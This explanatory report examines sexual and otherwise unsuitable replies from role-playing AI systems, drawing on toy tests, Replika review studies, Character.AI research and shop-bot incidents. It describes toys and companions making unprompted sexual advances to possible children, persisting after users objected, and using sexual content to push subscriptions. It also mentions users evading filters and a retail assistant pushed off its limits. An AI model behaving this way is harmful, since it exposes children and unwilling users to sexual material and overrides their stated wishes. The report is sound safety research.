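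Training a model to play characters can also weaken its protection against harmful requests. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for role-play lowered its average score on three safety tests from 95.06 to 83.32. The paper gives examples of models failing to refuse harmful requests while playing Stephen Hawking as well as Gaston, so a respectable character is not a reliable safeguard. These tests used deliberate requests, so the drop applies to output that users try to elicit.

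The closest recent measurement from real users comes from *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a companion service modelled on Character.AI, with characters based on 500 popular ones from that site, and ran it on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. For a week, 102 adults who had used such services before talked to the characters. OpenAI's moderation filter screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked those it flagged. They recorded 23 exchanges (0.13%) as sexual. Violence was far more common, at 9.6%.

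Deng and colleagues did not separate sexual exchanges started by the user from those started by the character. Based on the exchanges they recorded as sexual, the rate of unprompted sexual replies could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1 in 750. Interviews with 16 users of existing services suggest that both kinds occur. One man said he repeatedly started sexual conversations with a female character, while another participant said that characters sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that".

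The true number of sexual exchanges could be higher than 23. A moderation filter may miss text that is only suggestive, and participants knew a university was storing their conversations, which may have made them more careful. The sample is also too small to rule out an unprompted rate of 1 in 5,800, even if users had requested all 23 exchanges, and that rate would matter to a large service.

In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures. They sent 100 messages to each of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and a researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged between 10% and 16% of the replies inappropriate. The definition was broad and included encouraging emotional dependence or discouraging friendships. Many of the messages were written to provoke a bad reply,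 and each conversation lasted only one round. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a model makes a sexual remark in reply to an ordinary question, such as one about a sword in a game.

Measuring the rate directly would require innocent messages, many different roles and a very large number of replies. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a researcher would need about 100,000 replies for each role to expect ten failures. A company that can run the model automatically could do this cheaply, and most of the cost would come from checking the replies.

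### From a rare reply to a daily count

Suppose that a deployer has reduced unprompted sexual replies to 1 in 10,000. If its service handles 20,000 sessions a day, with 50 replies in each, the model writes a million replies a day and about 100 of them are failures. The chance that a given session contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

and 0.005 × 20,000 sessions gives about 100 affected sessions a day. At the rate of 1 in 750 that Deng and colleagues recorded for all sexual exchanges, including any that users had requested, the same service would have about 1,300 such replies a day.

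The count of sessions assumes that every reply has the same chance of failing, regardless of the character or what came before. If failures were not independent, the average could still be 100 failed replies, but the number of sessions affected would change. For example, if one flirtatious reply made the next more likely, so that failures came in runs of five, the same 100 replies would fall in only 20 sessions. Fewer customers would be affected, but each would have a much worse experience.

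Characters are also unlikely to carry equal risk. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 sessions are with one character whose description focuses on her looks, and she produces all 100 failures. Her failure rate is then 1 in 200 replies, and about 89 of her 400 sessions contain at least one failure, while the service's overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A tester who held five full sessions with her would have a 71% chance of seeing the problem, compared with 2.5% if the failures were spread evenly over all characters. The deployer would do better to test each role separately, starting with those whose descriptions mention beauty, romance or a flirtatious manner.

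## How limits weaken over a long conversation: tests of talking toys

The context grows with each message, and a character that gives suitable replies in the first minute of a conversation may not do so in the fortieth. The daily counts for a large service don't reflect this, because they were calculated as if every reply were equally likely to fail. Consumer groups and journalists have tested for this problem in talking toys, which run on models made for adults and are sold for children as young as three.

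### Lost text and imitation

Two processes can weaken a character's limits. In the first, the software removes old text because the context is full or because the deployer has set a shorter limit to save money. Suppose a toy badger called Bramble has a 200-word system prompt that says the model is talking to a five-year-old. If the software keeps only the latest 2,000 words, the instructions start to disappear after 1,800 words of talk, or about twelve minutes at 150 words a minute. A better program would always keep the system prompt and drop the oldest messages, but it could still lose the message in which the child said she was four.

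In the second process, the model still has its instructions, but it also imitates the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Bramble's 200-word prompt makes up 20% of the context at 1,000 words but only 2% at 10,000 words, which is a little over an hour of talk. As with Juniper's prompt, this share does not measure the prompt's influence. A model told to reply only in French would probably still be doing so after an hour, because all the earlier replies it imitates are in French. An instruction to avoid adult subjects starts to lose that support once one of the character's own replies has gone slightly beyond what the instruction allows.

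The two-genre simplification used for Mara, the character at the forge, shows how small steps add up. This time the two possibilities are a chat with a child and a chat between adults:

odds of an adult chat after n messages = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is how many times more likely a message is to appear in an adult chat than in a child's. Suppose the instructions set the starting odds of an adult chat at 1 to 999, and every message is slightly too grown-up, with an r of 1.5. The probability of an adult chat is then about 5% after ten messages and 77% after twenty. The instructions set only the starting odds, while every new message multiplies the odds again.

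The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a chat could seem harmless for a long time and then change quickly. Twenty messages about dinosaurs, each with an r below 1, would instead make an adult reply less likely than at the start. On this account, even a long chat drifts toward sexual content only if it is already moving in that direction.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows (quoted in Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025). OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

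### More questions, more chances to fail

A bad answer in a long session can also be due to chance rather than drift, since a toy may answer a question that it refused the day before. In WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, a producer asked the Alilo Smart Bunny where to find matches in the house, and it declined to answer. When a reporter asked a similar question on another occasion, the toy suggested a kitchen drawer and offered to explain how matches work.

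If a toy fails on 2% of risky questions, a chat with five such questions has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and a session with sixty has about a 70% chance. The tester would see a toy that behaved well at first and badly later, even though its limits had not weakened.

To test properly whether a toy's limits weaken over a long conversation, researchers would need to ask the same question many times in new sessions and many times late in long ones, then compare the failure rates. The best-known toy tests made a less rigorous comparison.

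### Kumma and two other toys in 2025

*Trouble in Toyland* is an annual safety report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. For the 2025 edition, Murray and colleagues bought four toys with built-in chatbots and managed to test three of them fully:

- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and had no age setting.
- Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, with the user's age set to five.
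- Grok, a plush rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, also set to age five.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence or to send the user to an adult. Kumma was the least strict. When a researcher asked what cocaine was, it gave a short answer, called the drug harmful and suggested talking about something fun.

The researchers then held conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. One with Kumma started with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date. The researcher then mentioned a sexual subject, and Kumma immediately explained it. When asked for more, it listed several practices and asked which would be most fun to explore. In other exchanges, Kumma gave explicit practical advice and brought up sexual role-play scenarios unprompted, including some between teachers and students. In that last conversation,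 the researcher had raised several sexual topics and pursued them more persistently.

The researcher chose the subject, so the output was elicited at first. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to use the same word. FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, similarly objected in Newsmax's *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026) that the testers "used some words children would not use". But the testers' wording doesn't explain the ideas Kumma added. Each of its replies added more sexual material to the context, and many ended with a question that invited the user to continue. Kumma usually kept a chat going with follow-up questions, which would have been harmless on a subject such as dinosaurs.

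Imitation would produce this pattern, but the evidence for drift is incomplete. Kumma answered the researcher's first openly sexual question in full, so it may never have had a limit on that subject. It was more guarded about sex in the short chats, which supports drift, but Murray and colleagues do not report asking it the same question in both short and long chats.

A less likely explanation is that the system prompt dropped out of the model's input as the conversation grew. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens, and GPT-4o accepts up to 128,000 tokens. The prompt would have dropped out only if FoloToy's software kept much less text than the model could take.

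Some of Kumma's other failures look like missing limits rather than limits that weakened during a conversation. It told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. FoloToy let users switch to other models, and Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when it used one from the French company Mistral. The report does not connect any of these answers with long sessions.

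Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes mistook "Hey Miko" for "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and the toy began talking about the game. A toy responds to the text its speech recognition produces, so a child can get an unsuitable reply to words they never said.

In long sessions, though, Miko 3 and Grok did much better than Kumma. Miko 3 normally retained nothing from one question to the next. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't tell him. A toy like this is less engaging, but it has no earlier conversation to imitate. Grok followed the conversation and still kept to its limits. It would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher asked whether they would have weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe.

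The result for Curio's Grok suggests that a toy can remember a conversation without its limits weakening, at least under this amount of pressure. The tests don't show which of Curio's choices made the difference, because the three toys had different instructions and probably different models and filters.

### What FoloToy and OpenAI did

According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for policy violations a day after the 2025 report came out, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. By December the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained sexual practices or how to light a match.

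Wang said FoloToy had switched to a more advanced OpenAI model. Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that FoloToy was still claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 some months later, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened a new account under another name.

A new account would have been easy to get. When PIRG tried signing up with five providers, only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use the model and whether the product was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

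FoloToy's changes seem to have worked. PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) says the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Because it is unclear which model the toy uses, other deployers cannot tell whether a better model, new instructions or a filter made the difference.

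### The panda that remembered

PIRG tested Alilo's rabbit in December 2025 and tested seven toys for the 2026 report. Two of the seven, the rabbit and a stuffed panda from GoLabs, gave sexually explicit answers. The times below come from Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* and KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

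| Toy | PIRG's report | When its limits on sexual content began to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | November 2025 | After about 10 minutes |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | December 2025 | After about 20 minutes |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | November 2026 | After about 20 minutes |
| GoLabs AI Panda | November 2026 | After 30 to 40 minutes |

The times are a poor way to rank the toys because they depend on how hard the testers pushed. Landymore notes that the rabbit needed more goading than Kumma had, and R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, told KERO that getting past the safeguards in 2026 took extended questioning. A child who never raised the subject might talk to either toy for hours without hearing anything sexual.

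Cross said that the rabbit and the panda began by treating the user as a child but lost that context over time. This could happen because a toy loses the text that mentions a child, or because it keeps that text but the later conversation influences its replies more.

The panda provides the best evidence of drift in these tests. It had a long-term memory and could pick up a conversation a month later. Once its limits had failed, switching it off and on again did not restore them. If the earlier failures had been due to chance, the panda should have gone back to refusing most such questions after the restart. The stored conversation is a more likely cause than missing instructions, because a toy's software would normally resend the system prompt when it restarts.

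The toy's memory also makes it less important that the testers were adults. Cross pointed out that a parent or older sibling could have an adult conversation with the panda before a younger child picked it up. The child could then hear sexual content without prompting it, because the earlier user had already done so.

A Turkish company, Elaves, told AFP that conversations with its toy, Sunny, will have a time limit and reset regularly to prevent drift. That should help if the reset erases what the toy has stored. Using the panda's power switch evidently did not erase what that toy had stored.

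Alilo's spokesperson told NBC News in December 2025 that the company was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". Alilo had a year to fix its rabbit, but PIRG concluded in 2026 that whatever it had done was insufficient. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* describes another toy from the same tests, Ebloma's ILY Yeti, which generally avoided mature subjects but suggested where to find dangerous objects. Ebloma seems to have guarded against mature content but overlooked physical danger, which is a different fault from the rabbit's.

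### A plush cat that described atrocities

In November 2026, NBC News published a test of the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised by its maker for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" for children aged three and up. In *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the toy described massacres in graphic detail and explained what gang rape is.

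World Journal's *AI玩具貓很會「講故事」 為何沃爾瑪、Target急下架* reports that testers asked the toy cat about some of the worst events in history, including the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and it mentioned rape in its answer. When they followed up with questions about sexual violence, it listed several forms and the reasons attackers use them. It declined to explain how to use the nerve agent sarin but described how sarin kills. It did not reply to questions about antisemitism or about using a gun.

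Diario Popular's *Retiran de Walmart, Target y Macy‘s un peluche con IA para niños* adds that the cat offered to say more about mass killings and rape as a weapon, and promised to explain them simply. At another point, when it could not interpret a question, it said it could help only with safe, age-appropriate topics.

In these accounts, testers asked direct questions and the toys answered directly, with no gradual weakening of limits. The most likely fault is therefore a limit that was missing from the start. Contixo appears to have had some protection against weapons instructions but little against graphic history. NBC's result is weaker evidence on this point than it could be, because the accounts don't include session times or show whether the cat would have answered the same questions if they had been the first of the day.

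Unlike Kumma's answers, these were sober descriptions of real crimes, the kind an adult might want from a history assistant, so a filter trained to catch erotica could easily pass them. They were unsuitable because of the listener's age, and Contixo knew the age group it was selling to.

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the cat from their online stores. Contixo had advertised the cat as running on ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it was investigating whether Contixo used its models. Amazon did not respond to NBC at first. In December, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* reported that Amazon was removing most chatbot toys for children from its American site and would require brands to get approval before selling them. By then, New York and California had passed temporary bans on such toys.

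Amazon removed toys from eight brands, including Contixo, Alilo, GoLabs, Miko and Curio. The Miko and Curio toys had kept to their limits on sexual subjects in PIRG's 2025 tests. Campaigners had other objections to these toys, such as constant listening and discouraging children from leaving, so a toy's removal is not evidence that it produced sexual text.

### How often children hear such things

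The tests show that these failures are possible but give little idea of how common they are. If a tester held three long sessions with a toy and one turned sexual, a standard 95% confidence interval for the toy's failure rate would run from about 0.8% to 91%. Even that range would apply to children's use only if the tester talked to the toy as children do, and PIRG's researchers deliberately did not.

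Larger tests have the same difficulty. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, tested the plush alien Grem, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu and Miko 3 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 27% of the toys' responses were not appropriate for children. These included content about drugs, self-harm and unsafe role-play, so the figure is not a rate of sexual replies, and it would change if the testers asked different questions. Later in 2026, Common Sense Media tested five toys with more than 600 prompts, and all five failed its safety checks.

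University of Cambridge researchers watched children play with Gabbo, another Curio toy. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews describes their study, published in March 2026, as the first to observe a group of children and parents with a commercially available AI toy. Gabbo did not talk about drugs, but it was bad at taking turns in conversation, which led to misunderstandings and interrupted the children's games. One group is far too small to rule out a rare sexual reply. Curio also makes the rocket that had done well in PIRG's long sessions, so the result may not apply to a toy like the panda.

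## Companion chatbots that make sexual advances

Sexual talk is harder to manage in companion chatbots, which offer a continuing personal relationship with an AI character, than in toys. A toymaker can aim for none at all, but some of a chatbot company's customers want a romance and others want a friend, and one model may have to serve them all. If the company also trains that model on users' ratings, the preferences of users who enjoy flirting can lead it to flirt with users who don't.

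The best-documented case is Replika, an app that the company Luka launched in 2017. Each user customises one companion and can set the relationship to friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. By March 2022, some users found their companions overly flirtatious, according to Fortune (2022).

### How votes can teach a model to flirt

Replika users can give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A company can use such votes in two main ways. It can fine-tune the model on replies that users liked. It can also have the model write several replies to each message and send the one that a second program predicts users will like best.

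Suppose an app has 1,000 users and one shared model. The 250 users who want romance spend more time on the app and each rate nine replies a day, while the 750 who want a friend each rate one. So 2,250 of the 3,000 daily ratings come from users who want romance.

| Users | Share of votes | Approve of a flirtatious reply | Approve of a friendly reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 who want romance | 75% | 90% | 60% |
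| 750 who want a friend | 25% | 10% | 80% |

The app's approval figure for each kind of reply is an average weighted by votes:

flirtatious: 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

friendly: 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.65

The app favors flirting, although three-quarters of users want a friend and nearly all of those users dislike being flirted with. If the app gave each user equal weight, friendly replies would win by 75% to 30%.

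The effect on users depends on what the company does with the votes. Suppose 5% of the model's replies are flirtatious. Among the replies that get an upvote, the share is 5.4%, so fine-tuning the model to match them would change little, and it would take about ten such rounds to reach 10%. Choosing among several candidate replies would have a much faster effect. If the model wrote ten candidates each time and the software always preferred a flirtatious one, about 40% of the replies each user received would be flirtatious (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though the model itself had not changed.

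The problem gets worse when users leave. If half of the 750 quit the app because of the advances, approval of flirting rises to 79% and approval of friendly replies falls to 63%, so the product would appear to be improving in the company's own figures.

All this assumes the software predicts approval for an average user. A program that used the relationship each person had chosen could pick friendly replies for the 750.

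### What Replika's maker has published about ratings

The most detailed account comes from a 2021 talk by Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). Replika had been paying to use GPT-3 and wanted its own model. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Twitter conversations, then compared versions by the share of their replies that users upvoted. To raise that share, the team trained the model on upvoted replies that GPT-3 had previously given Replika users. By then the app handled more than 10 million messages a day and generated ten candidate replies for each request. The slides do not include the rule for choosing among the ten.

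Luka itself warns of a risk in this method. In an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, it writes that it uses votes to fine-tune its language model and that they can make the model "prioritize likability over accuracy". When users upvote replies that agree with them, the model may start agreeing too much. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, which tested Replika and Character.AI, reports results that fit this description. The researchers had another model play nine troubled users, and Replika's companions answered with curiosity and care but almost never with disapproval. The researchers classed 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful in some way. They designed the conversations to reach risky subjects and used paid accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode, so the figure is not a rate of unprompted advances.

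Replika may have learned to flirt from users' votes, but neither Fedorenko nor the company's post says so. The inference is plausible because a model trained to earn upvotes would become more flirtatious if flirting earned more of them. But Luka has not published how users voted on flirtatious replies. The Twitter conversations and GPT-2's own training text probably contained flirting, so the model might have made advances without any votes. Luka says it runs A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model, so it could have compared how versions trained with and without the votes responded to the same innocent messages.

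Replika tells users on its help page that feedback "helps your Replika learn and improve over time". Users could easily think this means a downvote corrects their own companion. But according to the engineer's talk and the safety post, votes train a model shared by everyone, so one person's objections are a handful among millions.

Other developers have tried to learn from only some users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes training Meta's BlenderBot 3x on public conversations while trying to avoid learning from people who wanted to trick it into toxic replies. The paper reports that the chatbot gave safer responses than its predecessor in challenging situations. The method would help less with the invented app, because its 250 romantic users are sincere customers, and a program that screens out troublemakers would have no reason to discard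 their votes.

Some companies aim for repeat visits as well as approval. Chai Research, which runs another chatbot platform, claims that training on human feedback raised user retention by more than 30%. Retention alone has the same weakness as votes, since an overall rise can hide the loss of a smaller group who left because of unwanted advances.

### Eight hundred complaints about Replika

The largest study of these advances comes from Drexel University in Philadelphia. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, began with 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the American Google Play store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They narrowed these down in four steps:

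- They removed 51,730 reviews that were shorter than six tokens, and so lacked context, or longer than 68, which would have cost more to process.
- A program that detects sentiment picked out the 35,105 negative reviews among the rest.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo, working from a definition of online sexual harassment, flagged 1,040 of those as relevant.
- Human annotators read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

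The researchers had first tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 reviews that two people had labelled. They agreed almost completely with each other, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the model's labels gave a score of 0.80 on a similar scale. GPT-4 did slightly better, at 0.84, but cost too much to use on all 35,105 reviews.

They then sorted the 800 reviews by what had happened. A review could belong to several groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

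| Complaint | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Persistent advances, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic talk used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of ratings, stop commands or relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
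| Unwelcome role-play | 23 | 2.9% |

In the second group, the companion kept making sexual advances after people said no, asked it to stop or mentioned a partner. One possible reason, based on Fedorenko's slides, is that the 2021 model could process at most 100 tokens, or about 75 words, at a time. After a few short messages, an objection could have no longer been in the model's input unless the software stored it elsewhere. This cannot explain an advance in the very next reply, where the model was more likely imitating the earlier flirtation.

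The 85 reviews about failed safeguards are the best evidence in the study that the advances were unprompted, because many of these users had told the app what they wanted. One had chosen the brother setting specifically to avoid advances and got them anyway. Others had paid for a sibling or mentor. Some who chose a romantic partner also complained that the companion was far more sexual than they had expected. Another user found that it kept trying to start a relationship however often they downvoted it, as one would expect if their votes were averaged with other users' votes.

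Thirty-nine reviewers said the advances kept Replika from being the platonic friend they had hoped for, and 24 said its sexual behaviour got in the way of emotional support. Another 111 raised concerns about privacy or about children using the app. Twenty-one identified themselves as minors, and Namvarpour and colleagues noticed that these reviewers expressed disgust more often than fear.

Complaints of sexual harassment peaked at 2.97% of Replika's monthly reviews, apparently in December 2022. (The paper gives the year as 2023 at one point, but its data end before then.) Complaints had increased after Replika adopted GPT-3 in 2020, and again after its avatars began sending selfies in September 2022. At first, only female avatars sent erotic selfies; male avatars began sending them in the month complaints peaked. Complaints fell sharply when Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023.

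This timing suggests that the advances were partly a product decision, since votes may have made the model more flirtatious but did not give it the ability to send pictures. The study cannot separate the effect of votes from that of product decisions, because Luka changed its models and features within a short period and press coverage may have prompted more people to complain.

Namvarpour and colleagues suspect that users' feedback was part of the cause. They cite research which found that Replika's primary users were young men, a group more inclined to start offensive exchanges with chatbots, and they argue that optimising for such users could produce a companion that suits other users badly. They did not test this, and the reviews contain no information about age or gender. Their proposals include letting users set firm limits at the start and providing a word that reliably stops an interaction.

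### How far complaints can be trusted

The 800 complaints are 0.8% of the 102,585 reviews that passed the length limits, but this is not the share of users who received an unwanted advance. It could be too high as an estimate of that share, because most users never write a review and upset users have more reason to. It could also be too low, because the sentiment filter would have dropped a generally happy review that mentioned unwanted flirting, and the long reviews, which the researchers excluded to save money, probably contained some of the most detailed accounts. Nobody checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed over. A review also gives only the customer's side, and may leave out an earlier joke that led to the advance.

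Screenshots are better evidence because they show the companion's own words. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 posts and excerpts of Replika conversations that 10,149 people had shared on Reddit up to March 2023. They found harmful behaviour in 29.3% of them, which included verbal abuse and false information as well as harassment. People share the exchanges they find most striking, so this percentage probably overstates how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

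Zhang and colleagues' classification is more useful here because it sorts companions' roles by who started the harmful behaviour and how far the companion took part. A companion that makes an unprompted advance is classed as a perpetrator, while one that goes along with a user's harmful idea has a lesser role. A company that labelled its logs this way could count unprompted advances separately from elicited ones, which is not possible with the reviews.

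### Advances that end with a price

In the 93 reviews about subscriptions, the companion commonly became romantic or sexual, sometimes within the first few messages, and the app then asked for money to continue. Several people received a blurred but recognisably sexual picture, followed by an offer of the premium plan. One got this on the seventh message, supposedly because the companion had missed them. Another reported a price of $110.

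A language model could start flirting by itself, but Luka must have built the blurred picture with a payment screen behind it. It is less clear whether the company also instructed companions to lead users there. According to some reviews, the app used simple keyword detection to reserve certain subjects for paying users, so an accidental advance could have triggered the offer just as a planned one would. One user complained that this kept them from talking about a personal problem that was somewhat sexual. An outsider would need Luka's scripts and instructions from the period to settle the question.

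Namvarpour and colleagues found Replika ads in Facebook's public ad library that were active in the summer of 2024. The ads promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies, and listed Replika as the payer. Luka, the company behind Replika, had removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023. PC Gamer reports that the company said it had never intended the app for sexually explicit content, while users pointed to earlier ads that promised sexual relationships.

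Advertising may also affect what the model learns. If romantic ads bring in more people who upvote flirting, and the company trains its model on everyone's votes, people who came for a friend get a more flirtatious companion. This too is inference, since Luka has not published figures on how the ads changed its user base or users' ratings.

### Too much and too little on Character.AI

On Character.AI, unlike on Replika, users write the characters themselves, usually with a greeting and a description, and share them with others. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million of these descriptions and analysed 2,468, some chosen for their popularity and the rest at random. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit communities for the site's users.

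Of the 1,468 popular characters, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, from a husband to a secret crush. Only 5% were clearly non-intimate, such as a sibling or an annoying friend. Violence or abuse appeared in 22%.

On Reddit, a small group of users said characters turned romantic or sexual too readily. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Others were disturbed when characters flirted during role-play between parents and children. Another shared a screenshot of a character describing coercive sexual behaviour and included a warning for readers affected by sexual assault.

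The role descriptions probably explain some of this. Some family characters had suggestive ones, such as a father whose description dwelt on his build and good looks. Ubisoft's developers had seen a physical description make a game character seductive. With the companion chatbots, the person who wrote the description may also have wanted something different from the person talking to the character. Some users blamed the characters' creators, while others blamed the person in the conversation and asked what they had done to make the character act that way. Many also believed that characters learned from other users' chats, a belief that Kieserman and colleagues report but did not test.

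The opposite complaint, that the filters Character.AI had added were too strict, was "far more common". The filters could cut off a reply halfway through or, according to one user, block kissing and cuddling. People said the characters had become dull and passive, and some exchanged advice on getting around the filters. The study gives no counts to show how much more common this complaint was. People who want more sexual content also have a practical reason to post, because another user may know how to get it.

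Children as young as 13 could use these characters on Character.AI while the researchers were collecting their data. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar everyone under 18. About a fifth of the popular characters were in school settings, and of those with a stated age, 21% included someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers also found descriptions that set up intimacy between an adult and a minor. They reported one character described as a paedophile, but it was still on the site several months later. The descriptions show what creators wanted from a character and are not evidence of what it said to any particular child, but they do indicate that the keyword filter on new characters missed some of the most obvious cases.

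### The other Reddit study

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) looked only at people who wrote about their own romantic or sexual involvement with an AI companion. The researchers used a series of text filters to narrow 1.38 million Reddit posts to 3,292, written between 2017 and August 2025. Most came from communities devoted to Replika or Character.AI. A program grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read samples from each group to name it.

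The group called "risky and undesired bot behaviour" contained 665 posts (20.2%). Many described unwanted or exaggerated sexual advances, but others were about companions that forgot a wedding date, talked nonsense, seemed to have a will of their own or had even lost interest in sex. The 20.2% therefore covers more than sexual advances, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for them.

These advances troubled users who had chosen a romantic character but did not accept everything it might do. The sample did not include people who wanted only a friend. One user had listed "possessive" among a male character's traits, and the character became sexually threatening and refused to let the user's own character leave. The user wondered whether that word was the cause and asked how to make him possessive in a healthy way.

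A larger group of 847 posts (25.7%) concerned the companies' rules, and many of these complained about filters on romantic and sexual content. This fits the imbalance that Kieserman and colleagues describe, although the group also includes posts about things like deleted chats and companies that don't answer their users.

Neither study shows that most people use companions for sex. *Me and My Bot* (2026), another study of Reddit posts, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with AI companions. Companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. The figure probably understates sexual use, because some communities prohibit explicit posts and people may not want to discuss sex with strangers. Even so, many users talk mainly about companionship, and a company that tunes its model for the most enthusiastic romantic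 users could easily misjudge what the others want.

### Why one setting disappoints both groups

The same product can draw both complaints at once. In the invented app, selection by votes made 40% of replies flirtatious, so a user who gets 20 replies a day gets eight flirtatious ones. Suppose the company adds a filter that removes 95% of these for all users. The 250 users who wanted romance lose almost all the flirtation they came for, while the 750 who wanted a friend each still get nearly three flirtatious replies a week, and some of them will keep leaving angry reviews.

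A looser filter would please users who want romance and annoy those who want a friend, and a stricter one would do the reverse. The company could instead calculate approval separately for each group. Among users who want a friend, friendly replies would then get 80% approval and flirtatious ones 10%. Among those who want romance, flirtatious replies would get 90% and friendly ones 60%.

Replika already had the information it needed for this, because users chose a relationship with their companion. According to its safety post, the software labels messages as romantic, among other categories, and uses the chosen relationship when composing a reply. Complaints from people who had chosen a brother or a mentor suggest that this setting influenced replies but did not reliably prevent sexual advances. A stricter design would discard every candidate reply labelled romantic for those users, although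 the labelling program would still miss some. It also would not protect a 14-year-old who selected the romantic setting, because the software would be following the user's choice.

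## Shopkeepers, service bots and brand characters

A shop's assistant has a much narrower job than a companion chatbot. Its customers want to buy a pan or trace a parcel, and have not chosen a romantic setting. There seems to be no published record of a model producing sexual text unprompted while playing a shop assistant, either in the early demonstrations of GPT-3 or since. Shop and service bots have failed in many other ways, usually because a customer persuaded them to abandon their role. A narrow role probably makes unprompted sexual text rarer, but does little to stop a customer who wants it.

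The closest retail case involved the clothing company Gap. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that Sierra, a start-up that supplies chatbots to businesses, apologised to Gap after a "bad actor" got the assistant on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. This happened fairly soon after the assistant's launch, according to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*. The failure was in the limits on which subjects the assistant would discuss. The user elicited the answers, and answering a question about a sex toy, which a chemist's assistant might have to do as part of its job, is very different from making an advance.

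### What a role prompt changes

The system prompt for Juniper, the assistant at the fictional kitchenware shop, limits its topics ("Discuss only our products, deliveries and returns") and sets its tone ("warm, a little cheeky"). The prompt influences the model's output but removes nothing learned in training, so the model can still write a sonnet, a cover letter or a love scene.

Amazon had the same problem with a tool for searching customers' product reviews. 404 Media's *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* reports that the tool also recommended racist books and, when asked, wrote a job application letter with made-up work experience.

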